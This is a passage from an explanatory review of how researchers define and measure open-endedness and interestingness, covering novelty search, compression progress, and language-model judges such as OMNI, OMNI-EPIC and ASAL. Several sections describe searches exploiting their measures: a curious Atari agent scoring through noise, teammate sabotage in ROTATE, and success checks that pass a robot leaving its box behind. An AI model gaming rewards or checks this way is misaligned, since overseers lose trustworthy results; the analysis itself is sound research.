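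The method also worked on an unintentional trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the banks move to random places whenever the getaway car leaves a maze. One type of curious agent kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would go off. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose even as it explored less. With the subtraction, the agent explored more of the maze and scored lower.

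Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not subtract exactly the random part of the error. Its noise estimates may also become less reliable as the agent travels further into unfamiliar territory. That is a serious weakness for open-ended search, which is meant to explore such territory.

The correct estimate is also unclear. The expected loss when predicting the lamp four steps ahead is 0.875 bits. Studying the lamp's rule further will not reduce this loss, but waiting three steps will reduce it to 0.469 bits. If only those 0.469 bits count as irreducible, subtracting them leaves losses of 0, 0.211, 0.333 and 0.406 bits for one to four steps ahead. These still rise with distance, so the lamp still passes. Excluding it requires subtracting all the uncertainty that remains given the history so far.

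Robin Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which further data one can obtain. More records of the lamp's flickering may not help someone predict it, even if opening the casing and finding a loose wire would. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss becomes more predictable to anyone who knows the full physical state of the coin. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether to call uncertainty irreducible when a better kind of model would remove it. This relativity has limits because some randomness is built into fundamental physics (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026), but such randomness is presumably not often what makes a design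 or a scientific paper hard to predict.

So estimating the irreducible part requires judging what somebody could have predicted, which needs another observer. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, that observer is the part of the network that predicts the variance. A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as the part that more learning would remove. Young shows that this disagreement depends more on how the networks were trained than on what they have left to learn. It can shrink to zero before they have learned everything they could.

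### What a search could get away with

Suppose a search generates many systems, estimates their losses from repeated runs, and keeps those that best fit the two inequalities. It can't succeed with pure static or a fixed cycle, but it can with a program that draws pictures and lets the background brightness wander slightly from one to the next. If the observer's loss includes brightness, pictures further ahead become harder to predict, while recent pictures still help predict them. A narrower loss that leaves out brightness would prevent this, but it might also miss features that turn out to be important.

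If the reward also depends on how steeply the losses rise, the search can increase it simply by enlarging the steps of a random walk, since doubling the step size quadruples the squared error. The rise is also easy to measure, because the walk's expected loss goes up by the same amount at every step, whereas a real lab's discoveries come irregularly. An observer with a short time horizon could easily rank the walk above the lab.

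*ROTATE* gives a small example of how a search can raise an observer's loss by making things worse. An agent chooses between actions A and B. One teammate earns 5 points with the agent whichever action the agent chooses, so the agent's regret is zero. Another earns 1 point if the agent chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. Regret serves as the loss here, so a search for the teammate with the most regret picks the second one if the agent sometimes chooses B. In a separate test game, giving weight to the teammate's competence reduced this kind of sabotage. The sabotage disappeared with one form of the objective, but with another its probability was still 0.21 at the highest weight tested.

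Subtracting an estimate of the noise would change which exploits work. The search would then have to find randomness that the estimator misclassifies as learnable, and such errors are most likely on unfamiliar artifacts. Even a perfect estimate would not exclude the lab whose changing fonts follow a learnable pattern, because that pattern isn't noise.

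## The argument that interestingness cannot be written down as an objective

A designer who notices one of these exploits can repair the measure, perhaps with a narrower loss or a better estimate of the noise. An older view, mostly from artificial life and evolutionary computation, is that repairs will never be enough, because nobody can write interestingness down as an objective for a search to maximise. Its supporters give at least four reasons: the steps towards a great result do not resemble it, interest depends on who is judging, an open-ended system outgrows any fixed measure, and the measures tried so far have failed. These arguments have different premises and don't all support the same conclusion, though people often treat them as one.

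### Deception

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a Chinese finger trap to illustrate deception, where a score for progress points a search the wrong way. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the trap, so the wearer must first push them together. A search for fast runners has this problem if it discards the precursor to wings. Lehman and Stanley expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious.

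They tested this by evolving a neural network to steer a simulated robot from a starting point to a goal within a fixed time, in each of two mazes. The robot sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions and the rough direction of the goal. Some dead ends ran close to the goal, so a robot could finish near the goal without being any closer to solving the maze. In the harder maze, the search had to explore robots with much lower scores before it could find one that succeeded.

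Every run used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Only the reward differed:

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

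In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding robots at random. In the medium maze, it worked but took about three times as many trials as rewarding novelty.

Novelty search scores a candidate x by how sparsely earlier candidates occupy the region around it:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates most similar to x, from the current population and an archive of past novelties, and dist measures how differently two candidates behaved. In the maze, dist compared only where the robots finished. With k = 3, a robot at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one at 20, 25 and 30 scores 25. Once many robots have crashed into the same corner, crashing there scores almost nothing, and the search has to find networks that can steer around walls.

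The result also held for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced controllers that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance.

Picbreeder allows a more direct test, because its visitors have bred many pictures that nobody set out to find. Researchers can make such a picture the target and run the same algorithm again. If the search fails, they can't blame the algorithm or its way of encoding pictures, since both were used to produce that picture before. Woolley (2012) presents an experiment on evolved images as showing that a search may miss an existing solution because the steps towards it often don't resemble it. Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to human achievement in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

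But novelty search also maximises an objective, and its formula fits on one line. The maze experiment therefore compares two written measures, and the one that ignored the goal did better. Deception is a reason not to score candidates by their closeness to a distant result, but it doesn't show that they can't be scored for interestingness. The Picbreeder visitors who kept the face that later led to the car did so because they liked it, not because they foresaw the car. Selecting images with a formula that captured what they liked would have kept the face too.

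How well the novelty formula works also depends on the maze and on how dist compares robots. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could earn novelty by wandering off in slightly different directions across the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness. In the enclosed maze, novelty search did much worse when dist compared robots only by their final distance from the goal, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats robots in different places as identical if they are equally far from the goal.

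Even in an enclosed maze, novelty search can keep producing robots that finish at slightly different points long after it has solved the problem. Each robot counts as new under the formula and performs a task that no earlier robot did. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that a human observer would find this underwhelming.

### Subjectivity

That verdict comes from a person, and the novelty formula doesn't include a person's judgment. Stanley and Soros raised the role of subjectivity in judging open-endedness at a workshop in 2016. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024), which compares research on the two subjects, also contains much of the reasoning. The standard definition of creativity requires something to be both novel and valuable, but what counts as either depends on who evaluates it and in what context. The philosopher Margaret Boden, for example, distinguishes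 what is new to one person from what is new in history, so a child who works out an old proof unaided is creative only in the first sense.

Suppose a system's open-endedness depends partly on whether its products are interesting, and what is interesting depends on the judge. A formula that takes only the products as input gives the same answer for every judge, so it must be wrong for some of them.

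Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, discusses a simple evolving system that, according to Hintze (2019), satisfies every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness as such. Someone who accepts the subjectivity argument could instead conclude that the requirements left out something only a judge can supply.

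A property can depend on a person and still follow a written rule. Whether a coat fits depends on the wearer, but a tailor can write a rule for fit that uses the wearer's measurements. A formula for interestingness could likewise take the observer's knowledge and preferences as inputs. The subjectivity of interestingness therefore rules out only formulas that leave out the observer. To rule out the others, supporters of the argument need a further premise, that nobody can describe an observer accurately enough. This may well be true of people, but it is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from subjectivity.

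### Outgrowing the measure

Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024) argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point. A measure relies on some model of how the system behaves, because somebody has to decide what to count. An open-ended system will eventually move outside its current model, and therefore outside any measure based on that model. They conclude that researchers should focus on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness.

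If someone measured Picbreeder by the variety of shapes in its pictures, and visitors somehow started publishing animations, the measure would miss the movement, which might be the most interesting thing about them. Soros and colleagues describe a distinction from Wolfgang Banzhaf and others that makes this problem more precise. A model describes a system's behaviour using concepts that a meta-model defines. Some novelties fit the existing model, and some need a new model built from the same concepts. The most radical need new concepts, as animation would here, because a still picture has no movement to describe.

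Stepney and Hickinbotham's evidence comes from eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which the molecules are small programs that can copy one another. According to *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), the programs developed various ways to counter parasites. Stepney and Hickinbotham first used generic measures of evolutionary activity, then measures designed for some of these innovations. They had to find an innovation before they could write a measure for it. A definition of open-endedness may also need to change. *Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (Stepney, 2021) applies a simple model of open-endedness to itself, which expands the concept.

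A fixed measure may still be useful even if most of this is right. A fixed model can register that something lies outside it, even if it can't describe what that is. A statistical model of Picbreeder's still pictures would presumably assign very low probability to an animation, if it could read the file. The 2024 definition relies on this, since it counts the growing errors of a frozen model as evidence of novelty. Taylor has also proposed a fixed reference point, the model that applied when the system began. Banzhaf and colleagues instead judged novelty against the current model, so once researchers have added a major evolutionary transition to the model, another of the same kind no longer counts as radical.

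Generic measures also avoid part of the problem, because they can track whether new components persist and spread without a description of what those components do. Channon combines five methods of analysis into a procedure for finding continuing trends in adaptive novelty, adaptive success, diversity and complexity. This is an alternative to writing a new measure for each innovation, though Geb's success on the earlier activity test suggests that a system can pass generic tests without impressing people.

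### Induction from failure

Zhang and colleagues argue from experience, basing their complaint about formulas for novelty and interest on about twenty earlier papers. For example, an agent might satisfy a novelty measure with many solutions that differ only superficially, which is roughly what the robots outside the maze did. They explain the pattern by Goodhart's law and conclude that a manually specified criterion is "unlikely to yield satisfactory results". This is weaker than claiming that no satisfactory one could exist.

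What we can conclude from the failures depends on how good the measures were. Song, in *A little taxonomy of open-endedness*, finds that researchers have developed rich concepts of open-endedness but tend to measure it simplistically. If the measures failed because they were crude, a better one might succeed.

The appeal to Goodhart's law also creates a problem for the argument. If the law rules out every formula, it should also rule out the language model that Zhang and colleagues use instead. If the damage from optimizing a measure is a matter of degree, the language model may be good enough, but so may some formulas.

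Lehman and Stanley, who support the wider argument, proposed a measure of impressiveness in *Beyond Open-Endedness* (2012), having noticed that systems could pass tests of open-endedness without producing anything impressive. They defined impressive artifacts as ones that "readily exhibit significant design effort", meaning that anyone can easily see how hard they were to make. Lehman and Stanley derived two heuristics from this definition, an artifact's rarity and the effort needed to re-create it, and applied them to pictures from an open-ended image evolution system. The heuristics distinguished pictures bred under different reward schemes and helped explain why particular pictures were or weren't impressive.

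This is consistent with the induction from failure, because Lehman and Stanley used the heuristics to analyse pictures that already existed. Selecting for the heuristics would be riskier. For example, an exact pattern of static is rare and very hard to re-create, but nobody sees effort in it. The definition excludes static by requiring that the effort be easy to recognise, which requires an observer. Lehman and Stanley later co-wrote the paper by Zhang and colleagues, which appears to include this attempt in its list of earlier ones.

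### Interestingness as compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks that one can write interestingness down. In papers from 2006 and 2009, he proposed that something is interesting to an observer to the extent that it helps the observer compress its data further. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, restate the idea in terms of a two-part code, which consists of a model and then whatever the model fails to capture. In symbols:

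progress = [L(M) + L(D | M)] − [L(M′) + L(D | M′)]

D is all the observer's data, including the new object. M is the observer's model before learning from that object, and M′ is the model afterwards. L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the data using the model. The model's length has to count because otherwise an observer could appear to compress its data to nothing by copying it all into the model.

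Here are three strings of 1,000 binary digits, with invented numbers. For simplicity, the observer has no other data.

| String | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half repeats the first | 20 + 1,000 | 60 + 500 | 460 |
| Random digits | 20 + 1,000 | 20 + 1,000 | 0 |
| All zeros, already a familiar pattern | 20 + 10 | 20 + 10 | 0 |

For the first string, including the repetition makes the observer's model 40 bits longer, but the data then takes 500 fewer bits to describe. The random digits have no pattern to find, and the observer has already found the pattern in the zeros. The first string also becomes boring once the observer has noticed the repetition, so interestingness changes as the observer learns.

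The proposal addresses all four arguments. It rewards what the observer learns now rather than resemblance to a distant goal, so nobody needs to know where a step will lead. The formula includes the observer's model, so different observers can get different results. In principle it can credit any regularity that a program can express, including those nobody listed in advance. If the proposal is right, the earlier measures failed because they were the wrong measures. It also excludes the flickering lamp, because an observer who already knows the lamp's rule has nothing left to learn.

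An observer can make compression progress on things nobody cares about. The research lab whose fonts change in a learnable way would keep supplying such progress, and a familiar counterexample uses encryption to supply much more. Suppose a machine encrypts a million zeros with a short key and shows the observer the result. It looks random, so the observer needs about a million bits to store it. The machine then reveals the key, and the observer can replace those bits with a short note that gives the cipher, the key and the number of zeros. This saves nearly a million bits, and the machine can repeat the process forever with new keys. A search that selected for compression progress would therefore tend to favor this machine over a scientist.

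Schmidhuber could reply that the machine really is interesting to an observer that wants only to compress. That is coherent, but the formula then defines what is interesting to a compressor, and we would need further evidence to connect this with what people find interesting. Soros and colleagues say that Schmidhuber's related theory of beauty as compressibility has arguably received little approval. That is hardly a refutation, but it suggests that the connection isn't obvious.

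### Forecasting future progress

Compression progress has a more practical drawback. An observer finds out how much progress an object offers only after learning from it, and an open-ended system has to choose among far more objects than it could ever study. To address this, Herrmann and Schmidhuber start from everyday speech, in which we call something interesting when we feel there is more to learn about it. They therefore redefine interestingness as expected future compression progress, and ask whether past progress can predict it.

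Imagine an observer trying more and more complicated models of one object. Usually each extra bit in the model saves about one bit elsewhere, so the total description stays the same length. Now and then a more complicated model captures a real regularity, and the total drops. Let m be the length in bits of the model that produced the last drop, and let t be the length that the observer has now reached. The gap t − m is the "stagnation length". The main theoretical result is that the probability of another drop is:

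2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

where n is the length of the object. Apart from the correction term, each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of further progress. If the last drop came at 100 bits, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 by 110 bits and about 1 in a million by 120. But the correction can multiply these figures by a power of the object's length, so the formula is informative only when the stagnation is much longer than log n.

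To state any such probability, one has to assume how likely different objects are in the first place. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three possibilities:

- The Length Prior favours short objects, as if a monkey had typed each one at random. The formula above holds, but another drop, if it comes, saves only about 2 bits on average.
- The Algorithmic Prior favours objects that a short program can produce, as if the monkey had typed the program. The formula still holds approximately, and another drop is worth far more. If the best description so far is 500 bits long and t is 100, a further drop would on average bring it down to about 300 bits.
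- The Speed Prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run. The chance of another drop is then close to zero, because a quick way to compress the object would already have turned up.

The proofs concern the best possible compression and convert model length into running time with the busy beaver function. This function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times are physically impossible. To test whether the pattern holds at realistic scales, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in the largest case, for up to 100,000 steps each. The average remaining progress again shrank as the time since the last progress grew. The Speed Prior gave less pessimistic results here than in the theory.

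The result gives a system a usable rule, which is to work on whatever most recently yielded an insight. But the rule almost ignores the size and number of past insights. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect the whole history to matter in structured subjects such as biology or the weather, where a long series of discoveries is unlikely to end abruptly.

The assumption about priors matters even more if the forecast guides a search. The theorem applies to objects drawn from the prior, but a search that keeps the objects with the best forecasts no longer draws from it. Such a search could favour objects that contain a trivial pattern at just the right depth to produce a recent drop. Neither the proofs nor the experiments cover objects chosen this way.

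### What the 2024 definition leaves to the observer

Hughes and colleagues mention Stepney and Hickinbotham's paper and disagree with it. They believe that quantifying open-endedness is possible and important, and their definition avoids some of the difficulties. It has no final goal that a step must resemble, so deception isn't a problem as long as people use the definition only to measure open-endedness. It includes an observer, so the result can differ between a mouse and an engineer. It also lets the observer's model keep learning, so the model can catch up when the system changes.

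The observer has to fix the loss function in advance, so Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument still applies to it. The subjectivity argument also applies, because the definition provides no formula for choosing a loss. Schmidhuber's proposal fills this gap by counting every bit equally, which is also why a million encrypted zeros can produce such a large reward.

Deception is a problem again if somebody uses the definition to search for open-ended systems. A search that keeps the systems with the best scores so far could discard one that starts slowly but would later have overtaken the rest. The lamp is another example for the induction from failure, because it satisfies both inequalities but almost nobody would find it interesting.

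So the definition moves the unwritten part of interestingness into the observer, mostly into the loss. This works well enough when the observer is a person, who can apply standards without being able to state them. When a trained model replaces the person, the standards are written down as the model's weights. Training produces those weights, so nobody has to state what is interesting. But an open-ended system can outgrow a fixed model as easily as a fixed formula.

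## Putting a model observer inside the search

The two inequalities in the 2024 definition describe an endless sequence of artifacts, but a search requires immediate decisions about single artifacts, such as whether to keep a picture or practise a task. To produce novel and learnable artifacts, a search therefore needs an observer that can judge one artifact at a time and whose judgements affect what the search does next.

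The observer in the definition cannot intervene in the system, whereas a proxy observer steers it. Hughes and colleagues allow that a system can be its own proxy observer if it observes what it produces and uses the feedback to improve. AlphaGo is one of their examples. In self-play, the program plays against its own policy, its search finds moves that the policy had not predicted, and it learns from them. The rules of Go determine who won, so a bad judgement soon shows up as a lost game. There are no comparable rules for whether a task or a picture is interesting. Earlier proxies for interestingness used simple quantities, such as the error in the agent's forecast of its own reward, and Hughes and colleagues propose using foundation models instead.

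They leave open whether anyone can optimise directly for open-endedness. They also say that steering an open-ended system towards any objective without losing the open-endedness is an unsolved problem, and warn that in a domain as broad as mathematics such a system may get lost in obscure theorems. None of the systems built so far optimises the two inequalities. Each substitutes something that a trained model can assess one item at a time.

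### Picking interesting tasks from a list

OMNI (Zhang et al.) weights each task by the agent's recent progress on it, and then by whether a language model classifies the task as interesting.

To measure progress, the program tracks the agent's recent success rate on a task and a slower-moving average of the same rate. It compares the two after a transformation f:

progress = | f(recent) − f(gradual) |, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

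The transformation magnifies changes at low success rates. A climb from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, but one from 80% to 90% counts as only 0.015. Because the formula uses only the size of the change, tasks the agent is forgetting also get more practice.

Progress alone can't tell a new skill from a trivial variation on an old one, and this is where the language model comes in. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, the procedure runs as follows:

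1. Among the tasks not yet sorted, the program takes the one with the highest success rate and puts it in the interesting set.
2. It gives GPT-3 the interesting set, presented as tasks the agent already does well, and asks for "True" or "False" on every task still unsorted.
3. Tasks marked "False" go into the boring set, and the program repeats these steps until it has sorted everything.
4. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

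For instance, once "collect wood" is in the interesting set, the model marks "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next task added might be "place table".

Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 numerical repeats and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. They also tested the method with GPT-4 in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks such as picking up a ball and then opening a door. A third environment, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, had no preset list of tasks. Given what the agent could and could not yet do, GPT-4 proposed three more tasks and wrote code defining when each was complete. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and above 60% in the kitchen.

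| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, interesting or boring (of 105) | Crafter, interesting only (of 15) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The language model helped everywhere, even on the full set of Crafter tasks, most of which it had marked for the agent to ignore. In Crafter and BabyAI it did about as well as an "oracle", a list of interesting tasks that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand. The difference between the two was statistically significant in only one comparison.

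It is less clear how much of this comes from a grasp of what interests people. The Crafter prompt contains three worked examples, and in them any repeat of a task the agent has mastered gets "False". So the prompt had already given GPT-3 examples of the rule that separated the 15 tasks from the 90. The same researchers wrote the oracle, so it applies the same rule. The kitchen prompt has no worked examples, but the rival methods in that experiment drew on random combinations of kitchen states, most of them far too hard for the robot. Much of GPT-4's advantage may have come from proposing tasks that a robot could do. In their experiments, the researchers did not ask people which tasks they found interesting.

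### Judging for the wrong learner

An instructive failure in the OMNI experiments involved synonyms. Zhang and colleagues added tasks such as "gather wood", which has the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 marked these as boring once the agent could do the original. That judgment would suit an agent that understood English, but this one received each task only as a set of word codes. It couldn't tell that "gather" and "collect" were related, so it had to learn each version separately.

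With GPT-3 as the judge, the agent learned 307 of the 630 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. With the oracle, it learned 389. When Zhang and colleagues added to GPT-3's prompt that the agent had no prior knowledge of language, the agent learned 393.

As with the mouse and the aircraft, whether something is worth learning depends on the learner, so a proxy observer with generally good judgement can still judge for the wrong learner. A small change to the prompt fixed the problem, but somebody had to notice it first, and the comparison with the oracle made it visible. In the kitchen, the possible tasks are endless, so no complete list of right answers could exist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could instead find such mistakes by reading the agent's success rates. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 revised their verdicts about synonyms after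 reading them.

Compound tasks caused milder problems. When the boring tasks included combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", the agent learned 96 tasks with GPT-3, 101 with the oracle and 67 with learning progress alone. Some of the differences between GPT-3 and the oracle were statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which needs less compute. It turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions lie close together. They grouped the descriptions into clusters and treated a task as interesting if it fell outside the clusters already covered. This worked as well as GPT-3 when the only tasks to reject were numerical repeats, but significantly worse when they included compounds. "Collect wood and stone" is a longer sentence than "collect wood", so the embedding can place it further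 from "collect wood" than it places "collect coal", although an agent that can already collect wood and stone gains little from doing both. The dull task got the higher novelty score even though no search was optimizing for that outcome.

In Crafter and BabyAI, the researchers wrote the whole list of tasks before the model judged any of them, and there was no extra reward for tasks that were more than acceptable. Yes-or-no verdicts on a fixed list put little search pressure on the judge. If half of all proposals are dull, and the judge wrongly accepts 4% of those while accepting every good one, only about one accepted task in 26 is dull. Zhang and colleagues expect pathologies in a different setup, where someone fine-tunes a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting.

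### Models that write the tasks and check them

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, did away with the list of tasks. Their system writes each task as a program, so in principle it could pose any problem that a computer can simulate, although the experiments used a single physics simulator. One cycle has five steps:

1. The program picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most like it, including ones that earlier agents failed. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
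2. A language model writes code for the simulated world and the reward, along with a separate function that checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
3. A model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the program discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
4. An agent, here a simulated R2D2 robot with six possible actions, trains on the task. It starts from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
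5. If the success function returns true, the task enters the archive as solved. Otherwise the model revises the task for another attempt, and after a set number of failures the task enters the archive as failed.

The check in step 3 exists because the generator sees only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this check to how a researcher gets an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to see whether anyone has had it before.

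In one of the five runs with real training, the agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interest check rejected one task. Either the generator rarely proposed dull tasks or the check was lenient, and these counts don't show which. The generator did adapt to the agent. For example, after the robot failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

In a longer run of 200 cycles, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that agents could solve every task. The run produced tasks as different as kicking a ball into a goal, delivering objects and crossing varied terrain. Many involved moving platforms, levers or other dynamic objects, which the seed tasks had lacked. But the accepted tasks also included groups of similar ones. Faldor and colleagues present one group, about fetching objects, as showing interesting variation, and the differences they mention include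 how many objects the robot must fetch and whether it has three minutes or five. The tasks also differ in their settings, but in Crafter a change of number was what marked a task as boring.

Two measurements support the claim that the interest checks matter. Faldor and colleagues embedded all the tasks, laid a grid over a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and counted the cells each method filled. The full system filled significantly more than versions without an archive or without any request for interesting tasks. They also counted the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solved, and that a foundation model rated as interesting given the tasks already solved. The full system also had the highest count on this measure, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

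The second measurement is partly circular, because a model judged what was interesting both in choosing the tasks and in grading the result. If the selector and the grader both favour tasks with colourful descriptions, for example, the score will rise as the archive fills with them. The grid avoids this problem, but it counts differences between texts, so it could also count tasks like the compound ones in Crafter, whose texts differed too.

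Faldor and colleagues compared one of their automatic judges, the success function, with people. In a study with 50 participants, human evaluations of whether the robot had succeeded matched the function only 72.7% of the time, though success should be much easier to judge than whether a task is interesting. They had also considered using a vision-language model to observe the robot, but in preliminary tests such models were not yet accurate enough.

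They argue that the success function is less open to reward hacking than the reward, since the agent never trains on it. This is true of the agent, but the function also determines which tasks the archive records as solved, and therefore which policies later agents start from. If the task is to carry a box across a bridge and the function checks only that the robot has arrived, a robot that leaves the box behind will pass. The system also revises a failed task and tries again, so a faulty check has several chances to appear, and the system keeps the first version that passes.

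Both the generator and the interest check learned their standards from human writing, so it is unclear how they would perform on tasks far from anything people have written about. Faldor and colleagues found no matches for their tasks online, but could not rule out that some resembled the models' training data. They hope a growing archive would help the models judge tasks further from human writing, and leave this for later research.

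### Scoring texts for quality and kind

OMNI and its successor check whether an item is good enough. Other systems keep whichever item scores best, so their searches continue to select for higher scores.

Quality-diversity algorithms do this separately for each kind of artifact. For stories, the designer might draw a grid with genres along one side and moods along the other. Each cell holds the best story of its kind so far, and a new story has to beat only the one in its own cell. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), by Bradley and colleagues, uses language models as the judges. Hughes and colleagues describe it as an evolutionary algorithm that uses the models to write variations on existing texts and to evaluate both the quality and the diversity of the results.

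Two kinds of model error can now keep a dull text in the archive. If the model overrates the text's quality, the text holds its cell until one with a higher score replaces it, and the algorithm can breed from it in the meantime. If the model misclassifies the text, it may land in an empty cell, where it has no competition. For example, a mediocre romance misclassified as horror could survive because the archive has no other horror stories.

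The grid limits the damage from a text that fools the model, because that text does not displace texts in other cells. The grid also limits open-endedness, because someone has decided in advance which differences between texts count, however well the model judges quality. Faldor and colleagues object that work of this type is often confined to a fixed archive with hand-crafted characteristics.

### Lasting novelty in a model's embedding

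*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to turning open-endedness into a score. Its method, ASAL, searches for the rules of an artificial world. Kenneth Stanley, who has argued against objectives, is a co-author.

The observer is CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns an image into a vector, and images with similar content tend to get similar vectors. ASAL runs a simulation with rules θ, draws its state at various times T, and obtains a vector v(θ, T) for each drawing. It then looks for the rules

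θ* = arg min_θ E_T [ max_{T′<T} ⟨v(θ, T), v(θ, T′)⟩ ]

where the angle brackets measure how similar two vectors are. For each moment, the inner part finds the earlier moment that looks most like it. The expectation averages these similarities over the run, and the search keeps the rules with the lowest average.

Suppose a pattern blinks between two pictures whose similarity is 0.7. Over four frames, the second frame's closest earlier match scores 0.7, but the third and fourth are exact copies of earlier frames and score 1, so the average is 0.9. A simulation that produced four different pictures, each with a similarity of 0.7 to the others, would average 0.7 and rank higher.

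This is novelty search within the history of a single world, with one nearest neighbour and distance measured by CLIP. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method "outsources the subjectivity" of measuring open-endedness to the function that represents the images.

ASAL applied the formula to simple worlds made of cells that are either alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive, from none to eight. That makes 18 situations with two possible outcomes each, and so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of rules, all of which ASAL scored. The highest-scoring sets produced shifting patterns that neither died down nor exploded. Conway's Game of Life, which many researchers regard as a model of how complexity can come from simple rules, ranked in the top 5%.

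That ranking is encouraging, but the top 5% of 262,144 worlds is about 13,000, so thousands may rank above the Game of Life. Kumar and colleagues infer that people would find the winners continually novel, because CLIP's representations resemble human ones. That is a premise of the method, and the ranking of one famous example is only a weak test of it. They also show that the world that scored best by CLIP travels further over time than one selected by raw pixels. But they plot both paths in CLIP's space, which gives an advantage to the world selected for its movement there.

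A fairer comparison comes from another of ASAL's searches, which looks for a set of worlds as different from each other as possible. Kumar and colleagues ran it with CLIP, with DINOv2 (a network trained on images without captions) and with pixels. To the researchers, CLIP's set looked slightly more varied than DINOv2's, and both looked clearly better than the pixel version. This suggests that a trained model matches human judgments of difference better than a simple formula does, though the only judgments here were the researchers' own.

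The search for open-endedness left out the richer worlds. Preliminary experiments hinted that Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, and Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, had trouble sustaining novelty. Kumar and colleagues also omitted neural cellular automata, in which a neural network sets the rules, because they suspected that these were too expressive and might yield no meaningful structure. This may be the paper's most informative remark about exploitation, because a world that can display more has more ways to keep moving through CLIP's space without doing anything a person would want to watch.

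A slideshow of unrelated photographs would score extremely well because every slide would be unlike the ones before it. Like the television with arbitrary channels, it would not be excluded by ASAL's formula, which has no term for learnability. The choice of world kept slideshows out of the experiment, since cells that follow 18 simple rules can't display photographs.

The score can also register novelty for only a limited time. CLIP's vectors have a fixed number of dimensions and are usually scaled to the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. Only finitely many points fit on that sphere if they must all stay some minimum distance apart. After enough frames, almost every new one must lie close to an old one, and the average similarity approaches 1 no matter how much novelty the world produces. In the 2024 paper's terms, a frozen embedding can detect at most finite open-endedness.

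### Later judges

ASAL has a third mode, in which a user supplies a phrase such as "a caterpillar" and the search looks for a world whose image matches it. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the user with Gemma-3, a small model that takes in both images and text. Gemma-3 proposes a target, ASAL searches Lenia for a simulation that meets it, and the cycle repeats with a new target. The judge now chooses what to look for next instead of measuring how far a world has moved from its past, and a separate score determines whether the search has found it.

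Splitting the job this way removes the ceiling in principle, because a model can keep inventing targets in words. But now either part can fail. Gemma-3 might propose targets that are only superficially new, and the search might find an image whose embedding matches a good target but that doesn't look like it to a person.

In Earle and colleagues' rebuilt Picbreeder, the judges instead choose parents from a small group of pictures at a time, much as the original visitors did. The system doesn't combine these choices into a single score for the search to maximise, but noisy and possibly adversarial images still spread through its archive.

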